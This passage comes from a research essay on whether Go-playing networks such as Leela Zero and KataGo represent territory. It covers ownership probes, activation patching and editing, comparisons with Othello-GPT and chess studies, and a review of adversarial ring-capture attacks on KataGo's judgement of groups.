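The existing data contain scores and optimal moves but not final ownership, so researchers would first need the solver to play each position to the end. The solver should follow every optimal line, because different optimal moves can give the same point on the board to different players. The test should use only points that have the same owner in every line. For the others, the exact score can still be used to check the ownership map's total.

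The results should exclude points the solver classifies as safe at the start. Husna shows a 9×9 position with 61 safe points and 20 unsafe ones. A head that predicted the safe points correctly and the rest at random would average 71 out of 81, or 88%, without solving any part of the endgame.

Researchers could also run the head on each position twice, once with Black to move and once with White. The solver would identify points like B1, whose owner depends on whose turn it is. A head that used only nearby stones would predict the same owner for such a point both times, so one prediction would be wrong.

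When KataGo's joint head disagrees with the solver, the network may have misread the position, or it may have correctly predicted that KataGo would play it badly. If KataGo keeps missing K1 in C.3, an ownership map that is well calibrated for its self-play should give Black some points that White would keep with perfect play. Having KataGo finish each position many times would separate these explanations. KataGo's mistakes can affect the map even when they don't change the winner. In one match from a C.11 position, KataGo was losing as Black when it made a mistake that increased the solver's margin from 0.5 to 1.5.

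The C.11 positions would suit a head attached to Leela Zero, which plays only on full-size boards. The solver's games could supply the earlier board states that Leela Zero's input requires. But all 371 positions come from one puzzle, so a good result would need to be confirmed on other endgames.

### Exact labels for life and death

Endgame puzzles mostly test borders, because the large groups are already safe. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides another source of exact labels, for groups whose survival is in doubt. In each problem, one player tries to make at least one of a set of crucial stones pass-alive, and the other tries to capture them all. The study tested two solvers on 106 problems from a reference book by the professional Cho Chikun. The better solver solved 83, each within five minutes.

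When the solver finds a way to live, it also identifies a *relevance zone*, the part of the board on which the proof depends. The proof still holds if stones outside the zone change, so researchers could vary them to make many versions of one problem and check whether a head keeps predicting that the group can live. They would have to avoid positions with larger gains elsewhere, since a player might do better by abandoning the group to take them. For dead groups, they could have the opponent move first, provided the solver proved that the capture worked.

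These labels apply only to groups, not to every point on an ownership map. In one problem, the solver found a second way to live that the book rejects because it leaves a smaller territory. Both answers save the group, but some of the points around it end up with different owners. The proof also requires only one of the crucial stones to survive. Problems with a single crucial chain would be the easiest to score, since a map doesn't show how the fates of several chains are linked.

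The most useful problems may be those with rare sacrifices. In two of them, a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays into the gap to capture in return. The solver's own network gave the losing side values of 0.99, and only search corrected them. Shih and colleagues suspect that such shapes were too rare in training. The same problems would test whether KataGo's ownership head recognises a group that lives in an unusual way. The solver's errors aren't evidence about KataGo, because its network has just five blocks of 64 channels.

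Larger collections of problems exist, but their answers are less certain. *TsuGO* (2026), a set for testing language models, relies on experts and a Go engine to check its solutions. An engine could make the same mistake that an ownership test is meant to find.

Very small boards can provide exact labels for every point. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) proves that Black, moving first on an empty 5×5 board, can win all 25 points. The correct ownership map is therefore +1 everywhere, and a nearest-stone rule has nothing to use because the board is empty. A poor map from the network might only mean that it had seen few boards of that size. Most solved boards are less helpful because a score, such as 8 on the 3×10 board, doesn't show which points Black gets.

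Even exact labels depend on the rules. On the 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under a simple ko rule in which a pass lifts the ban on recapturing, but wins by only 12 under positional superko, which forbids recreating any earlier board position.

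## Whether the network uses the territory a head can read

An ownership head attached to Leela Zero could predict the owner of nearly every point late in a game even if the network's own moves and evaluations didn't depend on the information the head reads. Whether such a network "knows" who owns the territory depends on how we define "know".

### What "know" could mean

The AI researcher Daniel Filan challenged people to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go, and many of the replies were about the word "know". One commenter compared the program's ability to moving an arm, which people can do without knowing how to build one. Another pointed out that someone could memorise a program's code and reproduce every move by working through it on paper, perhaps without understanding any of the moves. A third suggested that knowing a fact means having a fairly accurate model of the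 world from which the fact is easy to extract. By that standard, a good result from a small attached head would be strong evidence that Leela Zero knows who owns the territory.

A stricter view is that knowledge has to guide action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* tests this view on a go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its course. The kart also records everything its sensors pick up, including plenty of information about the track, but its steering doesn't use the recordings. If someone replaced a right turn with a left turn at the last moment, this kart would drive as if the left turn had always been there, while a kart that had planned for the right turn would steer badly.

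The essay then gives a counterexample in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. The map still seems to be knowledge, although no action ever depended on it.

Training an ownership head on a frozen trunk tests whether territory can be read from the network's activations. Swapping whose turn it is to move is closer to changing those activations and observing what the network does. For a Go network, it's clearer to avoid the word "know" and test three claims separately.

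| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A small model can read ownership from the activations | Train an attached head and compare it with one on an untrained trunk |
| The network's moves or evaluations depend on that information | Change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted |
| The information matches what players mean by territory | Check dead stones, seki, open areas and unusual shapes |

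A head can read information that the network never uses. The network can also depend on a feature that looks like territory on most boards but is something else. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have drawn several different conclusions from good probe results, some better justified than others.

Philosophers usually call what a probe finds a "representation", and some definitions require more than that the information can be read out. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria proposed by Harding, including that the system uses the information to perform its task and that it can misrepresent, so that a wrong representation helps to explain a failure. The paper rejects the misrepresentation criterion because misrepresentation explains nothing on its own. The criterion still suggests an easy check for Go. When an attached head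 wrongly classifies a living group as dead, Leela Zero's evaluation should be wrong in the same direction if it depends on the same information. Matching errors wouldn't prove that it does, since a difficult position could cause errors in two separate calculations.

### Leela Zero's value head

In an appendix to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du asked whether Leela Zero calculates each player's territory just before the game ends. Territory decides the winner at that stage, so counting it would be the obvious way to predict who wins. Du had not tested this, and nobody appears to have published a test since.

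The value head is small enough to examine weight by weight:

1. A 1×1 convolution combines the 256 channels at each point into one number, giving a single 19×19 grid. Any negative numbers become zero.
2. The next layer combines the 361 numbers in the grid into 256 value features, again replacing negative numbers with zero.
3. The last layer adds up these features. Six of them raise the evaluation, 49 lower it, and the other 201 have weights of practically zero. The function tanh then turns the total into the evaluation.

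Du found that in Leela Zero, points that raise the evaluation alternate with points that lower it, in two checkerboard patterns offset by one column. The network therefore doesn't count territory in the simplest way, which would be to put an ownership map in the grid and give every point the same weight.

The network might still be counting territory. Because the grid can't contain negative numbers, it can't hold +1 for one player's points and −1 for the other's. Leela Zero could get around this by putting evidence for the player to move on one checkerboard and evidence for the opponent on the other. Neighbouring points usually have the same owner, so a map with every other point missing would still give a good estimate of the total. But the estimate could easily be a point or two out, which would matter in endgames decided by half a point.

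The grid might also have nothing to do with local territory. The trunk could compute who is winning in some other way and copy the result to every point on the board. To test this, researchers could take a position that the player to move is winning by 60 points and change one stone so that a small group in the corner dies. The grid should change mainly around that corner if it represents local territory, but barely change if it represents who is winning, because the player is still winning easily.

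Wu replied to Du's question in a comment that the network almost certainly computes something close to territory, but perhaps "certainty-adjusted or variance-adjusted territory", with makeshift corrections for different kinds of uncertainty. A value head that only added up ownership values would need such corrections, because positions with identical ownership maps can have very different chances of winning, as in the earlier example of ten undecided points.

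Wu's answer is an informed guess rather than a measurement of Leela Zero. It is based on long experience with Go networks and on the territory-like channels that Wu found in 2017 in a network trained only to predict moves.

### Boards where a few stones decide the game

Du suggested setting up late positions in which moving a few stones reverses the value head's judgement. The arithmetic makes such boards easy to design. If every point has an owner and komi is 7.5, moving the border by one point changes the margin by two:

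| Black's points | White's points | Black's margin after komi |
|---|---|---|
| 183 | 178 | −2.5 |
| 184 | 177 | −0.5 |
| 185 | 176 | +1.5 |
| 186 | 175 | +3.5 |

If Leela Zero counts exactly, its evaluation should jump between 184 and 185 points, wherever researchers move the border. If it counts approximately, the evaluation should shift gradually over a wider range of margins. If a one-point change has a large effect on the left side of the board and none on the right, the network is either using something other than the total or misjudging one of the areas.

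The score on each board would have to be close, because with a 50-point lead the evaluation is already near its maximum and researchers would learn nothing from a change of a few points. They would also need to supply a plausible recent history for each board.

Another test changes the komi and leaves the stones alone. Leela Zero has no separate komi input, but the two grids that indicate whose turn it is also distinguish the player who gives komi from the one who receives it. Values between 0 and 1 in those grids act like a smaller komi. Wu recalled that many Leela Zero networks responded fairly sensibly to such values, while some of the later and larger ones gave nonsense. Training never included these values, so a nonsensical response would be poor evidence that a network doesn't count territory.

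Even perfect results on close boards would show only that the evaluation changes with the territory. The value head could be using different information from what an ownership head reads. To find out whether it uses the same information, researchers have to change the activations directly.

### Patching and editing

In *activation patching*, researchers run a network on one position but replace some of its activations with those from another. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of language models trained on board positions, calls the first position the *receiver* and the second the *donor*. The study uses 100 pairs of boards that differ as little as possible, so that few other differences can explain the result.

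For territory, the two boards could differ by one stone that decides whether a corner group lives. The group is alive on the receiver board and dead on the donor board. Researchers would copy the donor's activations at the group's points after one of the middle blocks, let the network finish its calculation, and compute

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{patched output}-\text{receiver output}}{\text{donor output}-\text{receiver output}}$$

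An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it reproduced the whole difference between the boards.

A large effect on the value head would show that its evaluation depends on the activations in that corner. But the patch copies everything the trunk has computed there, including the positions of the stones. A narrower edit changes only what the ownership head reads. For a 1×1 head with weights *w*ₖ, let *s* be the number that enters the tanh function. The smallest edit that changes it to *s′* adds

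$$\Delta a_k=\frac{(s'-s)\,w_k}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

to each channel *k* at that point. Changing the head's output from 0.8 to −0.8, for example, requires changing *s* from 1.1 to −1.1.

Suppose Black is to move and leads by 5.5 points, and one of Black's living groups, with its eyes, covers 12 points. Editing the activations to mark those 12 points as White's should reduce the margin by 24, to −18.5, and the evaluation should fall from a likely win to a likely loss. If Black leads by 59.5 points instead, the same edit leaves a lead of 35.5, and the evaluation should hardly change. An edit that lowered evaluations regardless of territory would probably lower both. The policy should also give a lower probability to a move that saves a threatened group once the activations mark that group as already dead. Edits of the same size in random directions would provide a comparison.

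Each block in Leela Zero ends by replacing negative numbers with zero, so an edit that pushes a channel below zero produces activations that never occur in normal play. Strange behaviour after such an edit might have nothing to do with territory.

The checkerboards are the other complication. The value head makes its grid using the same 256 weights at every point, so marking a whole corner as dead after the last block would shift the grid by about the same amount at every point there. Neighbouring points have opposite effects on the evaluation, so these shifts would largely cancel out, and the edit could fail even if Leela Zero does count territory. Edits at earlier blocks are more likely to work because the remaining blocks can still convert the ownership information into a form the value head can use.

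### The ladder experiment

Nobody appears to have run these territory tests, but Du used patching to study how Leela Zero judges ladders, the long chases that a single distant stone can break.

Du made 50 pairs of boards. Every board had the start of a ladder, with Black to move as the attacker, and one board in each pair also had a stone that broke the ladder. Du measured the log probability that the policy head gave to continuing the chase, then ran the boards without a breaker while copying in activations from the matching boards with one.

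| Board | Average log probability | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| No breaker | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| Breaker | −3.375 | 3.4% |
| No breaker, with channel 118 copied from the breaker board | about −2.88 | about 5.6% |

Copying channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect. The copied values are 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, a tiny part of the network's calculation. Channel 244 had the next largest effect, at 15.7%. Channel 118 also reacts about as early as it could, since in Du's example the breaker can't affect the ladder move before four blocks have passed.

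This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because changing the channel changed the choice of move. Channel 118 seems to respond to the stone that would break a ladder rather than to the ladder itself. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. Other parts of the network must therefore detect whether there is a ladder.

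Even the name "breaker detector" may be too broad. Du's experiment covered only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left, and follow-up work suggests that the other directions have their own channels. Du also used only two starting lengths, because Leela Zero performed much worse on shorter and longer ladders. How the network forms the signal is still mostly unexplained. Du found 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together they accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

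### When to call a feature "territory"

A channel or direction that affected Leela Zero's evaluation could likewise represent something similar to territory rather than territory itself. The table compares three features. In the first two, positive values favour the player to move.

| Place on the board | Final ownership | Colour of nearby stones | How settled the area is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's secure area | near +1 | positive | high |
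| The player's dead stones in enemy territory | near −1 | positive | high |
| Shared liberties in a stable seki | 0 | mixed | high |
| Open area in front of the player's wall | moderately positive | positive | low |

Ownership, nearby colour and settledness could all be useful for choosing moves, and patching any of them might change the evaluation. Ownership can be distinguished from nearby colour at dead stones, and from settledness in open areas. Researchers would have to include such cases in the patching experiment as well as in the head's test set, because a feature could have the right value at dead stones and still affect the evaluation only in open areas.

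A recent study of Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players, shows how easily a causal experiment can mislead researchers about what part of a network does. Removing one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, lowered the network's score for knight forks by an average of 2.78, while removing any other head in that layer changed the score by at most 0.14. These results suggested that the head detected forks, but removing it changed the score for pawn forks by only 0.10. The head affects the scores of knight moves more generally, and one of its strongest effects is to suppress pointless ones.

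Some of a network's features may not match any familiar concept. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) measured how combinations of stones affected a Go value network and compared the results with expert judgement. Some combinations fitted what Go players already believed, but others puzzled them. For example, two sets of three stones in the same position had two stones in common, yet one set favoured White and the other Black.

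A mismatch between a network's version of a concept and the literal definition isn't necessarily an error. Wu expects Leela Zero's version of liberties to be closer to the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group, which is what strong players count in a fight. A group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent must first make a protective connection. A probe for literal liberties would score the network as wrong here, even if its count was more useful. Territory is ambiguous too, because players use the word for secure areas as well as for areas they expect to get.

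### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, the network that predicts legal Othello moves, provides the clearest successes so far. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read the board from its activations. They then altered the activations until a probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and repeated the edit in each later layer. If the network used its internal board, it should predict moves that were legal on the altered board. They concluded that the representation could control the network's output. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* later showed that simple vector arithmetic, much like the ownership edit described above, could control the output accurately.

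Othello is an easier case than territory in Go, however, because the discs and the player to move determine exactly which moves are legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as finding that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In Go, the best move also depends on many other things, such as threats and ko fights, so a correct ownership map leaves many choices open.

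The effect of an edit also depends on its depth in the network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read 99.5% of squares correctly in each of the last three layers of an eight-layer network, yet edits in the last two layers had no effect on its moves. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They suggest that the network has already used the board before the last layers. In networks with only one layer, they could read the board but found no sign that the moves depended on it.

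Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, found a similar gap between reading and editing. The probes were most accurate in layer 6, but in about 28,000 attempts to replace the network's entire internal board, edits after layers 4 and 5 worked best. Editing one square could also change others. In one example, changing A1 also changed B2 in the internal board, and the network then gave a legal move too little probability. An edit that marks one Go group as dead could affect its neighbours in the same way, so researchers should check the whole ownership map after each edit.

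Another of Baldwin's experiments is closer to the territory question. Baldwin trained a new network on games that each had a favoured corner, with players choosing the legal move nearest it 80% of the time. A probe could identify the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on a network that had not been trained on such games still reached 93%, because the bias shows in the positions of the discs. When Baldwin edited the network's representation of the favoured corner, the most likely move sometimes changed, but the bias towards the original corner never fully disappeared. Stronger edits made the network's output incoherent.

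Ownership is closely tied to the stones on the board. An accurate ownership head might therefore be reading features that Leela Zero uses to track stones, and an edit might change those features instead of a separate representation of territory. If so, the edit should also change what probes read about the stones.

The network could still use territory even if editing its representation of territory didn't change its moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found hints that several circuits may predict legal moves in late Othello positions. If Leela Zero also calculates territory in more than one way, editing one of those calculations might not change its moves.

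### Concepts that don't always guide play

Research on other games shows that a program can contain relevant information and still fail to act on it. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering and colleagues examined an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. They combined probes with 100 test boards for each concept. By the end of training, the program could use all the helpful patterns they tested to win games. But in a quarter of the tests on dead and captured cells, it played in those cells, where a move can't affect the result.

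The probes also did worse on these cells than on most other patterns, so part of the problem may be that the network represents them less well. Another explanation, suggested by Lovering and colleagues, is that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it will win or lose anyway. A late Go move inside one's own territory is often just as harmless under area scoring. Such moves by Leela Zero would therefore be weak evidence that it can't recognise territory, and a fair test should use positions where wasting a move loses the game.

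The Hex study compared what the network represents with how the program plays, but it didn't change the representations to see whether play changed too. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* made that kind of change in language models. Whose turn it was remained perfectly readable throughout training. Training had reorganised the turn direction in the middle layers, but shifting the activations along that direction did not by itself determine the move.

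*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* used patching, attention-head analysis and a probe to show that Leela Chess Zero represents future moves and relies on them in some positions. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) then found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final policy chose a wrong one. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and in 97% of them the network's value head rated the position after the right move higher. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

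A network can therefore use information and still act on it incorrectly. The result is also a reason to test Leela Zero's policy and value heads separately. An ownership edit could change the evaluation but not the move, or the other way round, even though both heads take their input from the same trunk.

### Go terms in a language model

Programs that explain their moves in words let researchers compare a stated judgement with a decision. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested LoGos, a language model for Go, after further training on Go terms and commentary. *Atari* is a threat to capture a group on the next move, and a *sente* move is one the opponent has to answer.

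Chen and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of positions. In one position of each pair, a certain move created an atari that White had to answer. In the other, one stone was in a different place, so the same move no longer threatened anything. LoGos labelled the move correctly in both positions for only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1%, it called the move an atari both times. Its accuracy at recognising atari also fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more.

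LoGos rated the worse move higher more often when it had wrongly labeled that move an atari. In positions where the move threatened nothing, LoGos rated it clearly above the better alternative in 59 of 65 comparisons with the wrong label and in 11 of 22 without it. These figures leave out most positions, because LoGos often gave both moves a winning chance on the same side of 50%.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the label caused the preference, and something else about the shape could have produced both. They also examined the labels a model stated, while an attached ownership head is a probe that reads the model's activations. Their design would still suit territory well. Researchers could change one stone so that a group dies, then check whether the ownership head's prediction and Leela Zero's preferred move both change. This would take less work than editing activations, and cases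 where either stayed the same would show where an editing experiment was worth doing.

### What a readable feature is good for

An accurate ownership head can be useful even if Leela Zero never uses the information the head reads. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* uses KataGo's ownership map to set the strength of links between areas of the board. For this purpose, the map has to predict territory well, but KataGo's moves don't have to depend on it.

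A readable feature also gives causal experiments a starting point. Leela Zero's largest network has 40 × 256 = 10,240 combinations of layer and channel, too many to examine by eye. Researchers could use an ownership head to find the depth at which territory becomes readable and the channels that contribute most, then patch those first. The head's weights alone don't reliably rank the channels, because correlated channels can share or swap weight without changing the prediction.

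The strongest practical case for an ownership head is monitoring. It could flag positions where it classifies a large group as dead but the value head still predicts a win for the group's owner, and someone could then check those positions with a deeper search. Information the network doesn't use can also matter for monitoring. The discussion of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns out to be building a model of human psychology, which would be worrying whether or not the machine had acted on it.

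A monitor needs to work in the positions where the network fails, and these are often unlike the ones used to train the head. If the ownership head and the value head depend on the same mistaken features, their outputs will agree and the monitor will give no warning. Before relying on the monitor, researchers would have to test it on known blunders and count how many it catches.

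## Confident errors on ring-shaped groups

Ring-shaped groups are the best-documented case in which strong Go networks wrongly predict, with high confidence, that stones will survive. Such a group loops around and connects back to itself, with enemy stones inside the loop. On this small board, Black (X) has a ring of 16 stones.

```
    A B C D E F G
7   . X X X X O .
6   X X O O X O .
5   X O . O X O .
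4   X O O O X O .
3   X X X X X O .
2   O O O O O O O
1   . . . . . . .
```

The ring has one eye, at A7, which is also its last liberty. The seven white stones inside it have one liberty, at C5. If Black moves first, Black captures them by playing C5 and ends up with 25 of the 49 points. If White moves first, White plays A7, captures the ring and takes the whole board.

A human player sees the danger to a ring-shaped group by checking whether it has two eyes and which side would run out of liberties first, as they would for any surrounded group. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) judge in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur could save the rings in their example games virtually every time by capturing the group inside.

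### KataGo's predictions before a capture

After blocking the early-passing trick, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary that won by capturing ring-shaped groups. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary itself plays like a novice, ranking around 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

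KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. The prediction then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

More search sometimes corrects the error. Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it lost. KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten at 1,600 visits, but preferred a correct move in eight at 500,000. They also tested five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, and even a billion visits didn't produce a correct move in any of them. The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so most of its evaluations repeat the error until it gets close to the capture.

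### Breaking the ring

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of almost identical positions. In three pairs, one position had a complete ring and the other had a ring with a gap. They chose changes that did not affect the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently when the ring was dead.

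The clearest differences were in layer 26 of a 40-block network, where two of the 256 channels stood out.

| Pair | Fate of the ring | Change in the two channels |
|---|---|---|
| Position built by hand | dead | strong, across the whole board |
| Position from a real game | dead | strong, across the whole board |
| Position adapted from a real game | alive | visible but weaker |
| Ring already broken in both positions | no ring | nothing unusual |

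When Wang and colleagues gave the ring position to both the network and a later version that had trained on rings, the same two channels differed. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Wang and colleagues note that the two channels may reflect the error without causing it.

The channels might not be specific to rings. They change across the whole board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is, as might happen if they tracked the predicted winner. Breaking a dead ring changes KataGo's prediction of the winner, so it would change such channels too. Testing a pair of positions without any ring, in which moving one stone reverses the result, would help distinguish these explanations. Activation patching could then show whether the channels affect the evaluation.

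### Counting the same eye twice

David Wu has proposed an explanation in *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum discussion. Wu believes that networks learn a rule roughly like this: start anywhere on a group, walk along it in every direction and add up the eyes or liberties until the group ends. A convolutional network can carry out such a rule by passing partial counts from each stone to its neighbours, one layer at a time. On the small board, it would work as follows:

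1. Near the corner, the network detects one eye, at A7.
2. The stone at B7 passes on a count of one eye to C7, which passes it to D7, and so on around the ring.
3. After 14 steps, the count reaches A6, next to the same eye.
4. The count doesn't record where the eye was, so the network adds A7 again and gets two.
5. A group with two eyes is alive, so the network treats the ring as safe and the white stones inside it as dead. Black then seems to have no need to play C5.

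If a group doesn't form a loop, the count stops where the stones end and the total is correct. Wu says that networks also handle small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, which are extremely common. KataGo might well evaluate this small example correctly, partly because its input marks stones that have only one liberty.

The network's input favors the hypothesis that it miscounts eyes over the hypothesis that it miscounts liberties. The input already includes the liberty counts of stones that are close to capture, so miscounted liberties can't easily explain why the network still predicts a win at that stage. Miscounted eyes can, because a group with two one-point eyes is safe even though it has only two liberties.

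A loop sometimes saves a group, so a network can't solve the problem by treating every ring as weak. A *false eye* normally fails because the stones around it aren't all connected, so the opponent can capture some of them and destroy the eye. In a ring, those stones may be connected the long way round, and two false eyes can then be enough to live. The correct rule has to count each of these extra eyes exactly once.

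### Evidence for the hypothesis and ways to refute it

The best evidence for Wu's explanation comes from editing positions. Wu found that the error consistently disappeared when the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, even if the enemy stones inside were still trapped. This suggests that the loop matters, not just the presence of a surrounded group.

Other programs make similar errors. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another replication of AlphaZero, and found that all three badly misjudged rings. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a novice-level opponent should win practically no games. So the problem isn't peculiar to KataGo, although the networks may not all miscount in the same way.

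Large rings are also rare. Wu estimates that rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A simple rule that fails only on such groups would add very little to a network's training loss, so training would do little to replace it with a better one. Shih and colleagues suspect that rarity also explains their solver's confident errors about unusual sacrifices.

Wu put the chance that this account is broadly right at over 70%, but nobody has traced the count through a network. Several results would count against it:

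- **Rings with no eyes.** Counting zero eyes twice still gives zero. If networks are just as confident about rings that have no eyes and no prospect of making any, they aren't being misled by repeated eyes. Repeated liberties could still be the cause.
- **Longer rings.** A count needs more layers to travel around a longer ring, so the error should appear later in the network. If it appears at the same depth for every length, the count probably isn't passing from stone to stone.
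- **Other kinds of network.** If the error depends on passing information between neighbours, networks that can connect distant points directly should be less prone to it.

Tseng and colleagues have tested the last of these.

### Added training and a different architecture

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start 0.08% of self-play games, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved networks and tried two defences of their own. The table shows how often the new adversaries won when the defending program used 65,536 visits per move.

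| Defending network | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo from May 2024, with about 17 months of added ring positions | 56% |
| KataGo retrained over nine rounds against successive adversaries | 42% |
| Vision transformer trained through self-play | 78% |

All three adversaries captured rings, but the rings varied in size and in the stones they enclosed. After KataGo's developers added positions from an earlier adversary's games, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December 2023 network to 3% against the May 2024 network. A new adversary, which made unusually large, oblong rings, won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network, also at 4,096 visits.

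The added positions seem to have taught KataGo's networks something closer to a set of familiar cases than a general rule for judging rings. If the networks had learned a general rule, changing a ring's size or inner shape, which people consider a minor variation, should have made little difference.

Tseng and colleagues estimate that their vision transformer, which has no convolutional trunk, plays at the level of top humans when it uses 32,768 visits. It still misjudged rings, even on 11×11 boards, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The cause therefore can't be convolution alone. Wu had been unsure beforehand whether a transformer would have the same problem. A transformer could also learn to add up counts along connected stones, so the result weakens the convolution explanation more than the counting explanation.

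The rarity of large rings in training data explains these errors more convincingly than self-play does. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, because a network that plays only against copies of itself may never have its mistakes exposed. But a network trained on human games makes similar errors, as the ownership maps below show, and large rings are rare in both kinds of training data.

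Nobody appears to have published ring tests of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, including the transformers that joined its main run in August. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that training to fix blind spots was continuing through 2025, but gives no results for rings. The newer networks may be much better at judging rings, but the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that changing the architecture has solved the problem.

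### Ownership maps of 24 rings

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024, not including David Wu) presents ownership maps for 24 ring positions from the adversary's games against KataGo. It compares two ten-block networks, one fully convolutional and the other with transformer blocks in three of the ten places. The team trained both on a million online games between strong amateurs, then added an ownership head to each.

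The maps mark each ring, and the error scores appear to cover only the stones in the rings. If the correct value is −1 and the head outputs +1, the squared error is 4. An output of 0 gives an error of 1.

| Result | Convolutional | With transformer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Positions with an error above 1 | 20 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Positions with an error above 3.6 | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
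| Games lost to the adversary from ring positions | 70.4% | 23.9% |

An error of 3.6 corresponds to an output of about 0.9 for the wrong player. In almost half the positions, then, the convolutional network's head confidently assigned the ring to the side that would lose it. The transformer blocks helped a great deal, but an average error of 1.07 is still slightly worse than outputting 0 for every stone.

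The lower loss rate is weak evidence that the mixed network is safe from such attacks, because the adversary had trained against KataGo, not this network. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer also did well against the original adversary, but then lost most of its games to one trained to beat it.

An accurate ownership map didn't always mean good play. In positions 15, 16 and 24, the convolutional network's error was below 0.01, yet it lost between 67% and 93% of its games from the openings with the same numbers. The maps came from the endgame, when the ring's fate was settled, so the network could have recognised a dead ring at that stage but missed the danger earlier.

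This experiment is closer to an attached ownership head than the earlier probes of Go terms and patterns. However, Wu and colleagues describe freezing the trunk only for a separate test on ladders. In that test, a new head correctly predicted whether stones would escape 59.2% of the time with the convolutional trunk and 80.0% with the mixed one. Half the stones in the data escaped, but guessing wouldn't necessarily score 50%, because outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 counted as wrong. The ladder test shows that training a new head on a frozen trunk works for Go. In the ownership experiment, the trunks may have changed while the heads were training, so the ownership maps can't show what the original trunks contained.

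### Why ordinary games hide the error

A network can predict ownership accurately in ordinary games without learning what people mean by a living group. Adding up eyes along connected stones gives the right answer for nearly every group in practice, and differs from the human rule only when a large group forms a ring.

Suppose an ownership head gets 95% of points right in games without doubtful rings, and that such rings appear in one game in a thousand. If each ring causes 60 additional wrong points on a 361-point board, average accuracy falls by

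$$\frac{60}{361}\times\frac{1}{1000}\approx 0.00017$$

or less than two hundredths of a percentage point. Nobody would notice this in an overall score. A calibration plot could miss it too, because the errors would be spread among huge numbers of correct predictions with similar confidence. A test set of dead groups from ordinary games would help only if it happened to include rings.

Comparing the ownership map with the predicted winner might not reveal the error either, because both heads may rely on the same wrong evaluation of the ring from the trunk.

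### Retraining only the head

Nobody appears to have tested whether the error comes from the trunk or from how a head reads it. Researchers could do this by freezing a KataGo network from before December 2022, when ring positions were added to KataGo's training, and training a new ownership head on rings. The simplest choice is the 257-parameter head described earlier, which reads one point at a time and can't follow a ring around the board. If it predicted ownership correctly for new rings, the trunk's output must already contain most of the answer.

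The training positions would have to include living rings as well as dead ones. If every ring in the data died, the head could learn to detect rings and always predict "dead", perhaps using the two channels in which Wang and colleagues saw the largest changes. David Wu's additions to KataGo's training are a good example because they include versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties or false eyes. Each ring should also have a counterpart with a gap, and the data should include ordinary groups, so that the head doesn't become accurate on rings by getting worse at everything else.

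Researchers could train the head on rings from the original adversary's games and test it on the large, oblong rings from the later games. KataGo's defences failed when the rings changed shape, so new positions from the same games wouldn't be a hard enough test. Researchers should repeat the training after every block, as in the earlier design for Leela Zero.

| Result on new ring shapes | Most likely explanation |
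|---|---|
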